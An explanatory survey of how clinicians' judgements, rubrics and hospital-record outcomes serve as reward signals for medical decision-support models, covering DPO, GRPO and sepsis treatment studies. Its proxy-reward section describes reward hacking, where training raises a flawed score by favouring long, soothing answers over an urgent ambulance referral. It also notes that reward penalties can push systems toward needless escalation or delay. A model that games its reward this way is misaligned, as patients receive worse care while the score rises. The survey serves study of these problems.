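# Clinician Feedback as a Reward Signal for Medical Decision-Support AI

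## What a reward signal is and how clinicians' judgements enter it

A medical decision-support system is software that suggests a diagnosis, test or treatment to a clinician or patient. Many current systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Developers often then train the model further by having it answer medical questions, scoring each answer, and using an algorithm to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this score a reward. Clinicians are the obvious people to provide the judgements it is based on. They can compare two answers, rate a single answer, list what a good answer must contain, or write the answer themselves.

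By January 2026, more than 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for health information (Axios, *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors*, 2026). OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that 7 in 10 health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, when users have few other people to ask.

### A patient with chest pain

A man in his fifties writes to a decision-support system late one evening. He has had a tight feeling across his chest, on and off, since dinner. It feels similar to heartburn he has had before, but somewhat worse. He takes a tablet for his blood pressure. He asks whether he can take an antacid and wait until morning.

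The system might answer in any of these ways:

- Answer A tells him to call an ambulance now, explains why in two sentences, and adds that he should not drive himself.
- Answer B asks whether the pain spreads to his arm or jaw and whether he is sweating or short of breath, and tells him to call an ambulance if any of these is true.
- Answer C gives a long, kind and well-organised account of the causes of chest pain, and ends by advising him to see a doctor if it does not settle.
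- Answer D recommends the antacid and a night's sleep.

Nobody can tell from his message whether he is having a heart attack. Clinicians would probably agree that D is the worst answer, and might well disagree about A and B. Answer C is the awkward one because it reads well and contains nothing false, but leaves him at home.

### How training by reward works

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, developed around control problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. It starts by switching at random and, over many trials, settles on a sensible rule, which is called its policy.

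For a language model, the policy is the model itself. Given the man's message, it assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws one according to those probabilities, so the same message may produce answer C one time and answer A the next. In a training step, the model draws one or more answers to a prompt, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the answers that scored well more probable. This then repeats with other prompts.

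Lambert points out two differences between this and the thermostat. The score usually covers the whole answer, with no separate mark for each word or sentence. And in the standard arrangement, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, so the answer does not affect what comes next. The man never replies, so Answer B is scored before he can respond to its questions, even though its value lies in what he would say.

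### Four sources of the score

The most direct source of reward is the patient's outcome. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) studies treatment choices in sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and uses the recorded hospital outcome as the reward. For the man with chest pain, the equivalent would be whether he was alive and well some weeks later. Advice can receive a high score under this method without a clinician approving of it.

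A second source is a reference answer, which someone has written or accepted as correct beforehand. In *CURE-Med* (2026), a project on medical reasoning in many languages, a language model compares each answer with the reference and scores from 0 to 1 how closely they agree in meaning and clinical content. The full reward also includes points for replying in the language of the question and for following a set format, neither of which concerns medicine.

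Clinicians can also judge the answers directly, by rating them or choosing between them. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric hospital for testing language models, used the second method. When an automatic evaluator was unsure how to grade a piece of clinical work, a clinician looked at five candidate gradings, each with its reasons, and selected the one that best fitted the work. The researchers turned these selections into preference pairs, each recording which of two responses to the same case a rater preferred. The model trained on these pairs grades clinical work rather than advising patients, but the same procedure applies to advice.

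The last source is a rubric, a list of criteria with a point value for each. The rubrics used to train *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a medical language model, give each criterion a weight between −10 and +10. A second language model, the grader, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the weights into a reward between 0 and 1. A rubric for the chest-pain message might award ten points for telling the man to call an ambulance and subtract eight for advising him to wait.

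These sources overlap. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, show that checking an answer against a single known solution is a special case of rubric scoring, with only one criterion. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, build rubrics for hospital cases from what the care team actually did next, so the rubric draws on the patient's record. None of these sources guarantees that a clinician was involved, because either a physician or a stronger language model may have written the reference answer or the rubric.

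### Proxy rewards

None of the four is good care itself, which is what developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates the true objective, $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, from the proxy reward, $\tilde r(x,y)$, a measurable stand-in used in training. Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The proxy can be useful without matching the true objective's values, but it must preserve their order. If A is better for the patient than C, the proxy should score A above C. If it scores C higher, training pushes the model toward the worse answer.

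Further training against a proxy can also start to make answers worse. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which their real quality first improves and then declines, while the proxy score keeps rising. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on the examples it has seen and badly on new ones. Here the model earns more proxy reward on new prompts too, but the proxy was slightly wrong from the start. If clinicians skimming answers at the end of a shift tend to favour long and courteous ones, C has an advantage over A that has nothing to do with the man's heart. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score while what it stands for stays the same or gets worse.

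### From comparisons to a score

A clinician who prefers A to C has not produced a number. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score and that raters choose the higher-scoring answer more often, though not always:

$$P(A \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_C}} = \sigma(r_A - r_C)$$

The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer C is $P(A \succ C) = \sigma(r_A - r_C)$, where $r_A$ and $r_C$ are the answers' hidden scores. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, with $e \approx 2.718$, turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and C scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. Under this model, about 73 of 100 clinicians shown the pair would choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference counts.

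Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number, to assign scores that fit the recorded choices. The error for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. With the scores above, a choice of A adds an error of 0.31 and a choice of C adds 1.31. Training lowers the average error over all pairs. The trained reward model can then score answers that no clinician has seen.

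The method's scores reflect how often clinicians prefer one answer to another, but not why or what is at stake. Suppose clinicians prefer A to C 73 times in a hundred because C may kill the patient, and prefer another answer to its alternative equally often because the alternative is clumsily phrased. Both pairs get a score gap of 1.

### Raising the score without drifting too far

With a reward model in hand, training looks for the policy that maximises

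$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward. $D$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable internal numbers $\theta$, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with internal numbers $\phi$, gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved by averaging, over the answers the new policy gives, the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

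Suppose the starting model gave answer C with probability 0.10 and the policy now gives it with probability 0.40. The natural logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the reward for each such answer is reduced by about 0.14. A high enough score from the reward model can still outweigh this penalty.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for the kind of answer it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy close to such answers. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. The first reason is important in medicine because if clinicians compared only short, cautious replies, their choices are weak evidence of how they would judge a confident two-page treatment plan.

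### Training on preference pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to leave out the separate reward model. The policy that best solves the problem above has a known mathematical form, and from it one can work backwards to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a preference pair, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO. It is easiest to read with a shorthand: let $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive if the policy now gives answer $y$ more often than the starting model did, and negative if less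 often. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, the average is over all recorded pairs, and the other symbols are as before. Training minimizes the loss. At the start the policy equals the reference model, $h$ is zero for both answers, and each pair contributes $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training then doubles the policy's probability of A and halves that of C, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the next adjustment.

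DPO takes little compute and is widely used, but its preference pairs don't isolate clinical content. Unlike C, answer A sends for an ambulance, but it is also shorter, more direct and less soothing, and the loss does not identify which difference made the clinician choose it. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), which concerns medical models that read images as well as text, reports that, as a result, the trained model gets better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones while its clinical accuracy stalls. It proposes building each pair by editing only the clinically wrong words, so that the two answers share everything else.

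### Scoring answers as a group

Where a grader can score new answers during training, many developers use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Earlier methods trained a second large model to estimate what score to expect for each prompt. GRPO does without it. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Each answer then receives an advantage:

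$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\operatorname{std}$ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. A positive advantage makes each word of that answer more likely in future, and a negative advantage makes each word less likely. Suppose a grader gives the four chest-pain answers the rewards below, which have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.224.

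| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: call an ambulance now | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B: ask about warning signs | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C: long, reassuring overview | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D: antacid and sleep | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

These figures come from dividing the sum of the squared differences by four. Some software divides by three, which gives a standard deviation of 0.258 and advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39. *OR Else* (2026), a study of training algorithms, lists the choice of divisor among the things the estimate depends on.

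The advantage is relative, so it doesn't measure whether any answer was good enough. If four answers all leave the man at home and receive rewards of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the best of them gets an advantage of +1.34, exactly what A received for sending an ambulance. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the score. The training method in *ConRub-Med* (2026) handles such ties by having a model compare the answers in pairs, and it uses a verdict only if the verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places.

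### Why medicine is a hard case

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem within a second, but the result of medical advice may take weeks to appear and depends on much besides the advice. If the man follows answer D and wakes up well, an outcome reward counts D as a success. If he receives A, ignores it and dies, the same reward counts against A. Learning from outcomes therefore requires many patients and a way to account for everything else that happened to them, which is the central difficulty for work on hospital records. Developers must also choose which outcome to use. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, a systematic review of 46 studies, note that survival is only one candidate, alongside tolerability, cost, quality of life and how easily a patient can keep to the treatment. The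 treatment that does best in the short term may also do worse in the long term.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A needless trip to hospital wastes a night, while a missed heart attack can kill. A *Nature Medicine* study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for patients, found that an early version failed to send users to an emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians thought required it (reported in Healthcare Brew, 2026). A rubric can reflect differences in harm through its weights, but somebody has to choose them, and a heavy penalty for missed emergencies may train the system to send everyone to hospital. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for systems that can ask questions before advising. If information-gathering is rewarded too strongly, the system may ask too many questions, delay or escalate without need.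 With other rewards, it may commit to a recommendation after a single question or settle on a cautious middle option that does tolerably well in common cases.

Training can also produce more answers than any hospital could spare physicians to mark. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 20,000 medical prompts and drew 16 answers to each, so a single pass through the data produces some 320,000 answers. A language model marked them, using rubrics written by another model. *ConRub-Med* also relies on language models. Three different models propose criteria, and a further model keeps only those that all three support. Two medical experts, who did not know which rubrics were which, judged the results more clinically relevant than rubrics from a single model. This is useful evidence about the criteria, but comparing rubrics is very different from judging each answer, and a phrase like "physician-guided"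 can describe either.

Finally, many clinical questions have no single right answer. Nagar and colleagues observe that almost every plausible action in clinical care looks reasonable, so they used what the hospital team did next as a reference. They excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the record would show care that had gone well. Even so, a successful course of treatment proves only that one choice was good enough, not that the alternatives were wrong, and a policy that proposes an alternative may lose points for it.

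### Judgements for training and judgements for testing

Developers can use clinicians' judgements to train a model or only to test it, and announcements about medical AI often blur the two. Judgements used for training become part of the reward and change the policy's outputs, while those used only for testing measure a finished model without changing it.

The physicians' judgements in HealthBench have been used both to test models and to reward them during training. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 as a test consisting of 5,000 health conversations, each with physician-written criteria for scoring a model's reply. Gunjal and colleagues used it as a test in their main experiments. In a further experiment, they set aside 1,000 of the conversations for testing and used 3,500 of the others for training, with the physicians' own criteria as the reward in one of the runs. In *CLR-voyance*,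 by contrast, the training reward came from a language model with access to the patient's whole hospital record. Four board-certified physicians then checked the result by revising rubrics, grading answers and making blinded choices between pairs.

Reports on commercial products seldom describe clinicians' involvement in this much detail. Becker's reported in *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* that 260 physicians helped to develop ChatGPT Health and that many of them had also worked on HealthBench. Axios reported that the models behind OpenAI's product for clinicians had gone through physician-led testing. Neither statement establishes whether physicians' judgements were part of the reward used to train the models.

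A high score on physicians' criteria is some evidence that a model gives advice physicians approve of if the criteria played no part in training, but if they served as the reward, it shows mainly that the training worked. Developers also commonly produce several versions of a model and release the one that does best on the test. They rarely count this as training, but it also selects for the test score, if far more weakly than a training run that computes the score hundreds of thousands of times.

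## Studies of hospital records: rewards from outcomes and from past treatment

Hospital records contain the treatment each patient received and what happened afterwards, so they can supply a reward without anyone rating anything. Researchers have used them to train policies that read a patient's measurements and choose a dose. The training is offline, meaning the algorithm learns only from past cases and never tries a treatment on anyone.

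Sepsis is the standard example. Clinicians usually give intravenous fluids to raise blood pressure to a target. If that fails, they add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, and doctors still dispute the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

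### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, taken from the public database MIMIC-III, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other units.

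They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and recorded 48 variables for each block, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar condition, and the state is the group the patient falls into. The action is the combination of fluid and vasopressor doses the patient received in that block. Each dose has five levels, which makes 25 combinations. The reward is +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, and no other rewards are given.

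For every state and action, the researchers counted how often patients moved to each other state in the next block, and how often they died or left hospital. They ignored moves that occurred fewer than five times, which kept the policy to treatments that doctors used fairly often. From these counts, an algorithm works out the value of each action:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

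Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $T(s'\mid s,a)$ the share of patients in state $s$ given action $a$ who moved to state $s'$, and $R(s')$ the reward on arriving there. The factor $\gamma$, set at 0.99, slightly discounts later rewards. Suppose one dose leads straight to survival in 70% of cases and to death in 30%, while another leads straight to survival in 80% and to death in 20%. Their values are 40 and 60, so the policy chooses the second. Values for earlier blocks depend on those for later ones.

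### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

Trying the policy on patients could have harmed them, so the researchers estimated its value from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. This is off-policy evaluation. The usual method gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the policy's recommendations:

$$w_n=\prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

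The numerator $\pi_e$ is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action in block $t$, $\pi_b$ is the probability that doctors would take it, and $R_n$ is patient $n$'s discounted reward. For example, a patient might have three blocks in which doctors chose the recorded dose for similar patients 50%, 40% and 50% of the time. The patient's weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5), or 10, if the new policy would always have chosen the recorded dose, and zero if it would have chosen a different dose in any block.

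To avoid discarding nearly every patient, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened version of the AI Clinician that took its preferred action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time. A patient with one mismatch then keeps some weight, but if the 24 other actions share the 1% evenly, that weight is about 2,400 times smaller than for a full match.

The researchers built 500 versions and kept the one with the highest lower bound on its estimated value. The test records had no 90-day follow-up, so the outcome was survival to discharge. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. With survival worth 100 and death −100, a value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% actually died in hospital. The policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of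 the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommendations.

There are good reasons to doubt the estimate that changing two doses would halve deaths from sepsis. Attempts to develop new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years, so an effect that large would be extraordinary.

### Sicker patients and scarce matches

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who die more often, so treatment appears to cause deaths unless an analysis fully accounts for how ill each patient was. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) examined the effects of this in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using records of 19,275 sepsis patients from the same database. Three of them had also co-authored the AI Clinician study. They found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest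 patients. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the records held almost no evidence that withholding treatment would have been worse.

The comparison of mortality by dose has the same weakness. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose their policy recommended. The plot was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses matched. They repeated the plot for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anybody. Both plots were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Healthier patients receive little or no drug, and four of the five dose levels are tiny on the scale of the plot, so even random recommendations are mostly close to what healthier patients received. Four years later, *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis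 Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still relied on this kind of comparison to suggest that following its policy could improve survival.

Reweighting is more principled, but it can leave too few patients to evaluate a policy. In Gottesman and colleagues' test set of 3,855 patients, an average of 25 received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout, and their records averaged 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for the whole cohort. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. If doctors picked the policy's dose half the time in each block, about one patient in 8,000 would match over 13 blocks. The patients who do match are also unusual. One estimator ranked never treating anyone above every other policy, because the only patients left in the calculation had received neither drug.

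Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to the same oddity in the AI Clinician's published results, where a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that a death may barely lower a policy's score if the policy differs from the doctors in hard cases, since the estimate then gives those patients almost no weight.

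Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug score reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that their own policy had benefited in the same way, arguing that it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action, so most of the recommendations were not outlandish. But if only one patient in twenty receives the recommended dose at each step, very few patients will have a whole course of treatment that matches the policy.

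The states are somewhat arbitrary too. Gottesman and colleagues reran a clustering into 100 groups from different random starting points, and the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

### Rewards along the way

A patient may go through 20 treatment decisions before the outcome, and a single reward of +100 at the end doesn't show which ones helped. Jeter and colleagues complained that such a reward also doesn't account for what the drugs are meant to do. In their re-creation of the AI Clinician, one patient's blood pressure stayed below the usual target for much of a 15-hour stretch while the policy recommended no treatment. Their general point doesn't depend on this example, which is weak evidence about the original system because the re-creation used one-hour blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs.

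One remedy is to reward improvement in every block. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a model to predict the risk of death from the patient's current measurements, and uses the fall in its log-odds as the reward:

$$r=\log\frac{f(o)}{1-f(o)}-\log\frac{f(o')}{1-f(o')}$$

Here $f(o)$ is the predicted probability of death now and $f(o')$ is the probability one block later. A fall in risk from 20% to 10% gives a reward of 0.81. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) similarly adds the change in a mortality index to the final reward.

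Other researchers base rewards on scores that hospitals already have. One common reward subtracts points for organ failure, measured by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), and for rising lactate, a sign of disturbed metabolism. Rewards can also be based on a hospital's own protocol. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020), a review of 21 studies, describes a policy for taking patients off ventilators. The policy loses points for each extra hour of ventilation and gains them if the patient is stable after coming off.

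Each of these rewards relies on a guess about which measurements matter. Komorowski and colleagues defended their use of 90-day survival on this ground. They noted that in earlier trials, treatment aimed at blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had sometimes worsened long-term survival, and that experienced doctors warn juniors against "making the numbers look good".

Summed rewards can also be higher for a patient who dies early than for one who recovers slowly. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, tested several rewards, including one built from NEWS2, a bedside warning score that runs from 0 to 20. The reward for each block is minus the patient's score divided by 20, except in the last block, where it is 0 for survival and −1 for death. Ignoring the small discount for time, a patient who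 stays at a score of 10 for 18 blocks and survives totals −8.5, while another with the same score who dies in the third block totals −2. Across the whole cohort, the reward was still higher for survivors, but its link with survival was weaker than that of any other genuine reward in the comparison.

There was no settled answer by 2022, when Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, described "significant ambiguity" over the best choice of reward.

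### Inferring the reward from what doctors did

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the doctors' recorded treatment would be the best choice. If doctors consistently raise vasopressors when blood pressure drops, the inferred reward will include a value for blood pressure without anyone having to specify it. The records alone don't determine the reward, however. A reward of zero everywhere fits any record because it makes all treatments equally good, so the method needs further assumptions to exclude it.

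The classical method also assumes that the doctors were close to optimal. Tan and colleagues note that this assumption often fails, because expertise, hospital protocols and patients all vary. For example, Komorowski and colleagues' reply says that doctors commonly give too much fluid to raise blood pressure and urine output, which may damage organs later. A reward inferred from those choices would score this excess fluid as good care.

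Comparing whole courses of treatment relaxes the assumption that clinicians treated patients perfectly, because someone reading the records can judge that one stay went better than another even if neither patient received perfect treatment. However, collecting such judgements from clinicians is expensive.

### A reward learned from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues took their comparisons from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a hospital stay ends. They applied their method, Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR), to 25,370 intensive care stays from a later version of the Boston database.

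GPT-OSS-120B, a language model from OpenAI, read each summary and scored the stay from 1 to 5. Stays that ended in death scored 1 if the death was rapid and different care might have prevented it, or 2 if the decline was long or largely inevitable. Stays that patients survived scored 3 if they left severe damage, such as a new need for dialysis, 4 for a partial recovery and 5 for a good one. The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much the summary revealed about sepsis treatment.

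Two stays with different scores form a preference pair, and the Bradley–Terry model then applies to stays as it does to answers. A small neural network assigns a reward to the state and doses in each block, and a stay's total is the sum over its blocks. For each pair, training reduces

$$w_{ij}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\,m_{ij}-(R_i-R_j)}\big)$$

where $R_i$ is the total for the better stay and $R_j$ the total for the worse one. With $w_{ij}=1$ and $m_{ij}=0$ this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The margin $m_{ij}$ grows with the gap between the two scores, so a 5 has to beat a 2 by more than it has to beat a 4. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the score gap multiplied by both relevance ratings. A 5 against a 2, with relevances of 0.9 and 0.8, has a weight of 2.16, while a 4 against a 3 with relevances of 0.9 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.45. At equal relevance, the step from death to survival with severe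 damage counts exactly as much as the step from partial to good recovery.

A model produced these scores, and three clinicians who co-wrote the paper checked them by scoring 150 summaries themselves. On a weighted kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.910 between the model and a clinician and 0.917 between two clinicians. Some of this agreement is easy to reach because a summary normally makes clear whether the patient died. On relevance, agreement was lower, at 0.661 between the model and a clinician and 0.684 between two clinicians.

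The learned reward correlated more strongly with recovery than a reward for survival alone. Its correlation with days free of organ support was 0.48, against 0.38 for the survival-only reward, and its correlation with how independently patients could live after discharge was 0.59, against 0.41. Its correlation with survival was lower, at 0.57 against 0.64. When the researchers shuffled the scores among patients, every correlation fell to 0.12 or less, so the scores did contain information about individual patients' outcomes.

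They then trained one policy on each reward with the same algorithm. For each policy, they measured how outcomes changed as the doctors' doses moved further from its recommendations, after adjusting for age, SOFA score and other baseline measures. The table gives the change for each additional standard deviation of distance.

| Reward behind the policy | Log-odds of death | Days free of organ support, out of 7 | Hours until shock resolved |
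|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries (CN-PR) | +0.48 | −0.84 | +7.79 |
| Survival only | +0.50 | −0.62 | +5.12 |
| SOFA and lactate | +0.50 | −0.64 | +5.35 |
| NEWS2 | +0.31 | −0.49 | +6.46 |
| None (random doses) | −0.01 | +0.21 | −4.17 |

Patients whose treatment stayed close to the CN-PR policy spent more days off organ support and came out of shock sooner. The link between following the policy and mortality was about the same as for the survival reward. CN-PR also led on both recovery measures in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

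This is a more careful version of the dose-gap plot that Gottesman and colleagues warned about, but it has some of the same problems. It adjusts for how ill patients were at baseline but not for how they deteriorated afterwards, which is when doctors raise doses. CN-PR recommends minimal treatment for less severe cases, so if a patient starts in that group and then worsens, the doses given will be far from its recommendations however good the policy is. The bottom row of the table also shows that distance from random doses has a clear statistical link with recovery, though in the opposite direction. In Amsterdam it was also linked with mortality. The measure therefore reflects something about the patients as well as the quality of the policy.

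Some of the correlation between the scores and the outcomes used to judge them is also built in, because every death scores below every survival and the instructions to the language model mention dialysis, ventilators and where the patient went after discharge. Another weakness is that a summary covers the whole hospital stay, while the reward network learns from at most 72 hours of it. The doctor writing the summary also knows how the case ended, which may affect how they describe earlier treatment. The results do support the narrower claim that discharge summaries contain usable information about recovery that a survival reward leaves out.

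### A hand-built reward with safety constraints

In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) wrote their reward by hand. The study covers 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington who were insured by Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, and were receiving help from care teams. At each step the policy picks one of nine actions, such as watchful waiting or help with housing, food, substance use or a chronic illness.

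The reward subtracts points for emergency visits, hospital admissions and unsafe choices. It adds points when a patient's calculated risk falls, when the patient avoids an acute event, and when the chosen service matches the patient's main problem. A mask also removes inappropriate actions before the policy can select them. The mask is a stronger safeguard than the penalties, because a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh a penalty.

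The researchers estimated the benefit by simulation, using a second model to predict how 318 patients in a test set would fare under each approach. The predicted rate of acute events was 46% with the policy and 58% with usual care, a difference of 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 21.8).

The policy would have raised support for substance use from under 0.1% of interventions to 26% and cut mental health support from 34% to 4%, although the researchers had chosen an algorithm that they expected to stay close to existing practice. Their review of 200 charts found patients whose anxiety or depression seemed to stem from substance use. But the records contain so few examples of substance-use support that the model had almost no data on its effect. The matching bonus also rewards the designers' idea of the right service, whether or not that service prevents an admission. All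 the authors work at Waymark, a company in San Francisco, and they acknowledge that a randomised trial would provide stronger evidence.

### Beyond the records

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Later researchers showed doctors its advice, though not in live care. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used its dose suggestions in 24 patient scenarios, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied how clinicians responded to them in a visual interface. These experiments can show whether doctors accept the advice, but not whether patients benefit.

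TREWS monitors hospital records and alerts staff to possible sepsis. A 2025 review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, describes a prospective study of more than 590,000 patient encounters in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Doctors still choose the doses, so the study did not test whether a reward learned from records leads to better treatment.

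Researchers can still use records to detect a bad reward, such as one that ranks an early death above a slow recovery. Gottesman and colleagues also recommend using records to find which treatments already in use work best, and to suggest small changes worth testing. Records cannot show how patients would have fared on treatments that hardly anyone received.

These studies also cannot settle which reward is right. A policy has an advantage when it is judged on the outcome it was trained for, such as survival or recovery. For this reason, Tan and colleagues compared all the policies on outcomes they had selected themselves, rather than scoring each policy by its own reward. Patients and clinicians should decide whether an extra day off a ventilator is worth a slightly higher risk of death, and somebody has to make that decision before training begins.

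## Training experiments with clinicians' preferences and corrections

Hospital records show which treatment a doctor chose, but not what the doctor would have thought of the alternatives. To learn that, developers have to show clinicians several answers and record which they choose or what they correct. This is slow and expensive, and many studies that train on "preferences" use pairs that no clinician has compared.

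### From a choice or an edit to a training pair

In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) used doctors' choices to train a model to turn a doctor-patient conversation into the doctor's written note. They wanted the model to be small enough for a hospital to run itself, and started from LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta.

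In the first rounds of preference training, the researchers labelled the policy's note as rejected and a note on the same conversation by Google's language model Gemini Pro as preferred. They checked in each round that Gemini's notes were generally better.

Physicians provided feedback in the last two rounds of training. For each of 147 conversations, the policy wrote three versions of two note sections, one for the patient's account and one for the assessment and plan. Three internal medicine physicians read the conversations, picked the best and worst versions of each section, and corrected mistakes in the best. The researchers paired the corrected version with the worst one and discarded the middle version, which gave 294 preference pairs per pass through the conversations. They trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, then repeated the process with notes written by the new policy so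 that the physicians would judge mistakes it still made.

Pairs like these could also train a reward model, but most of the experiments below use DPO or a variant of it.

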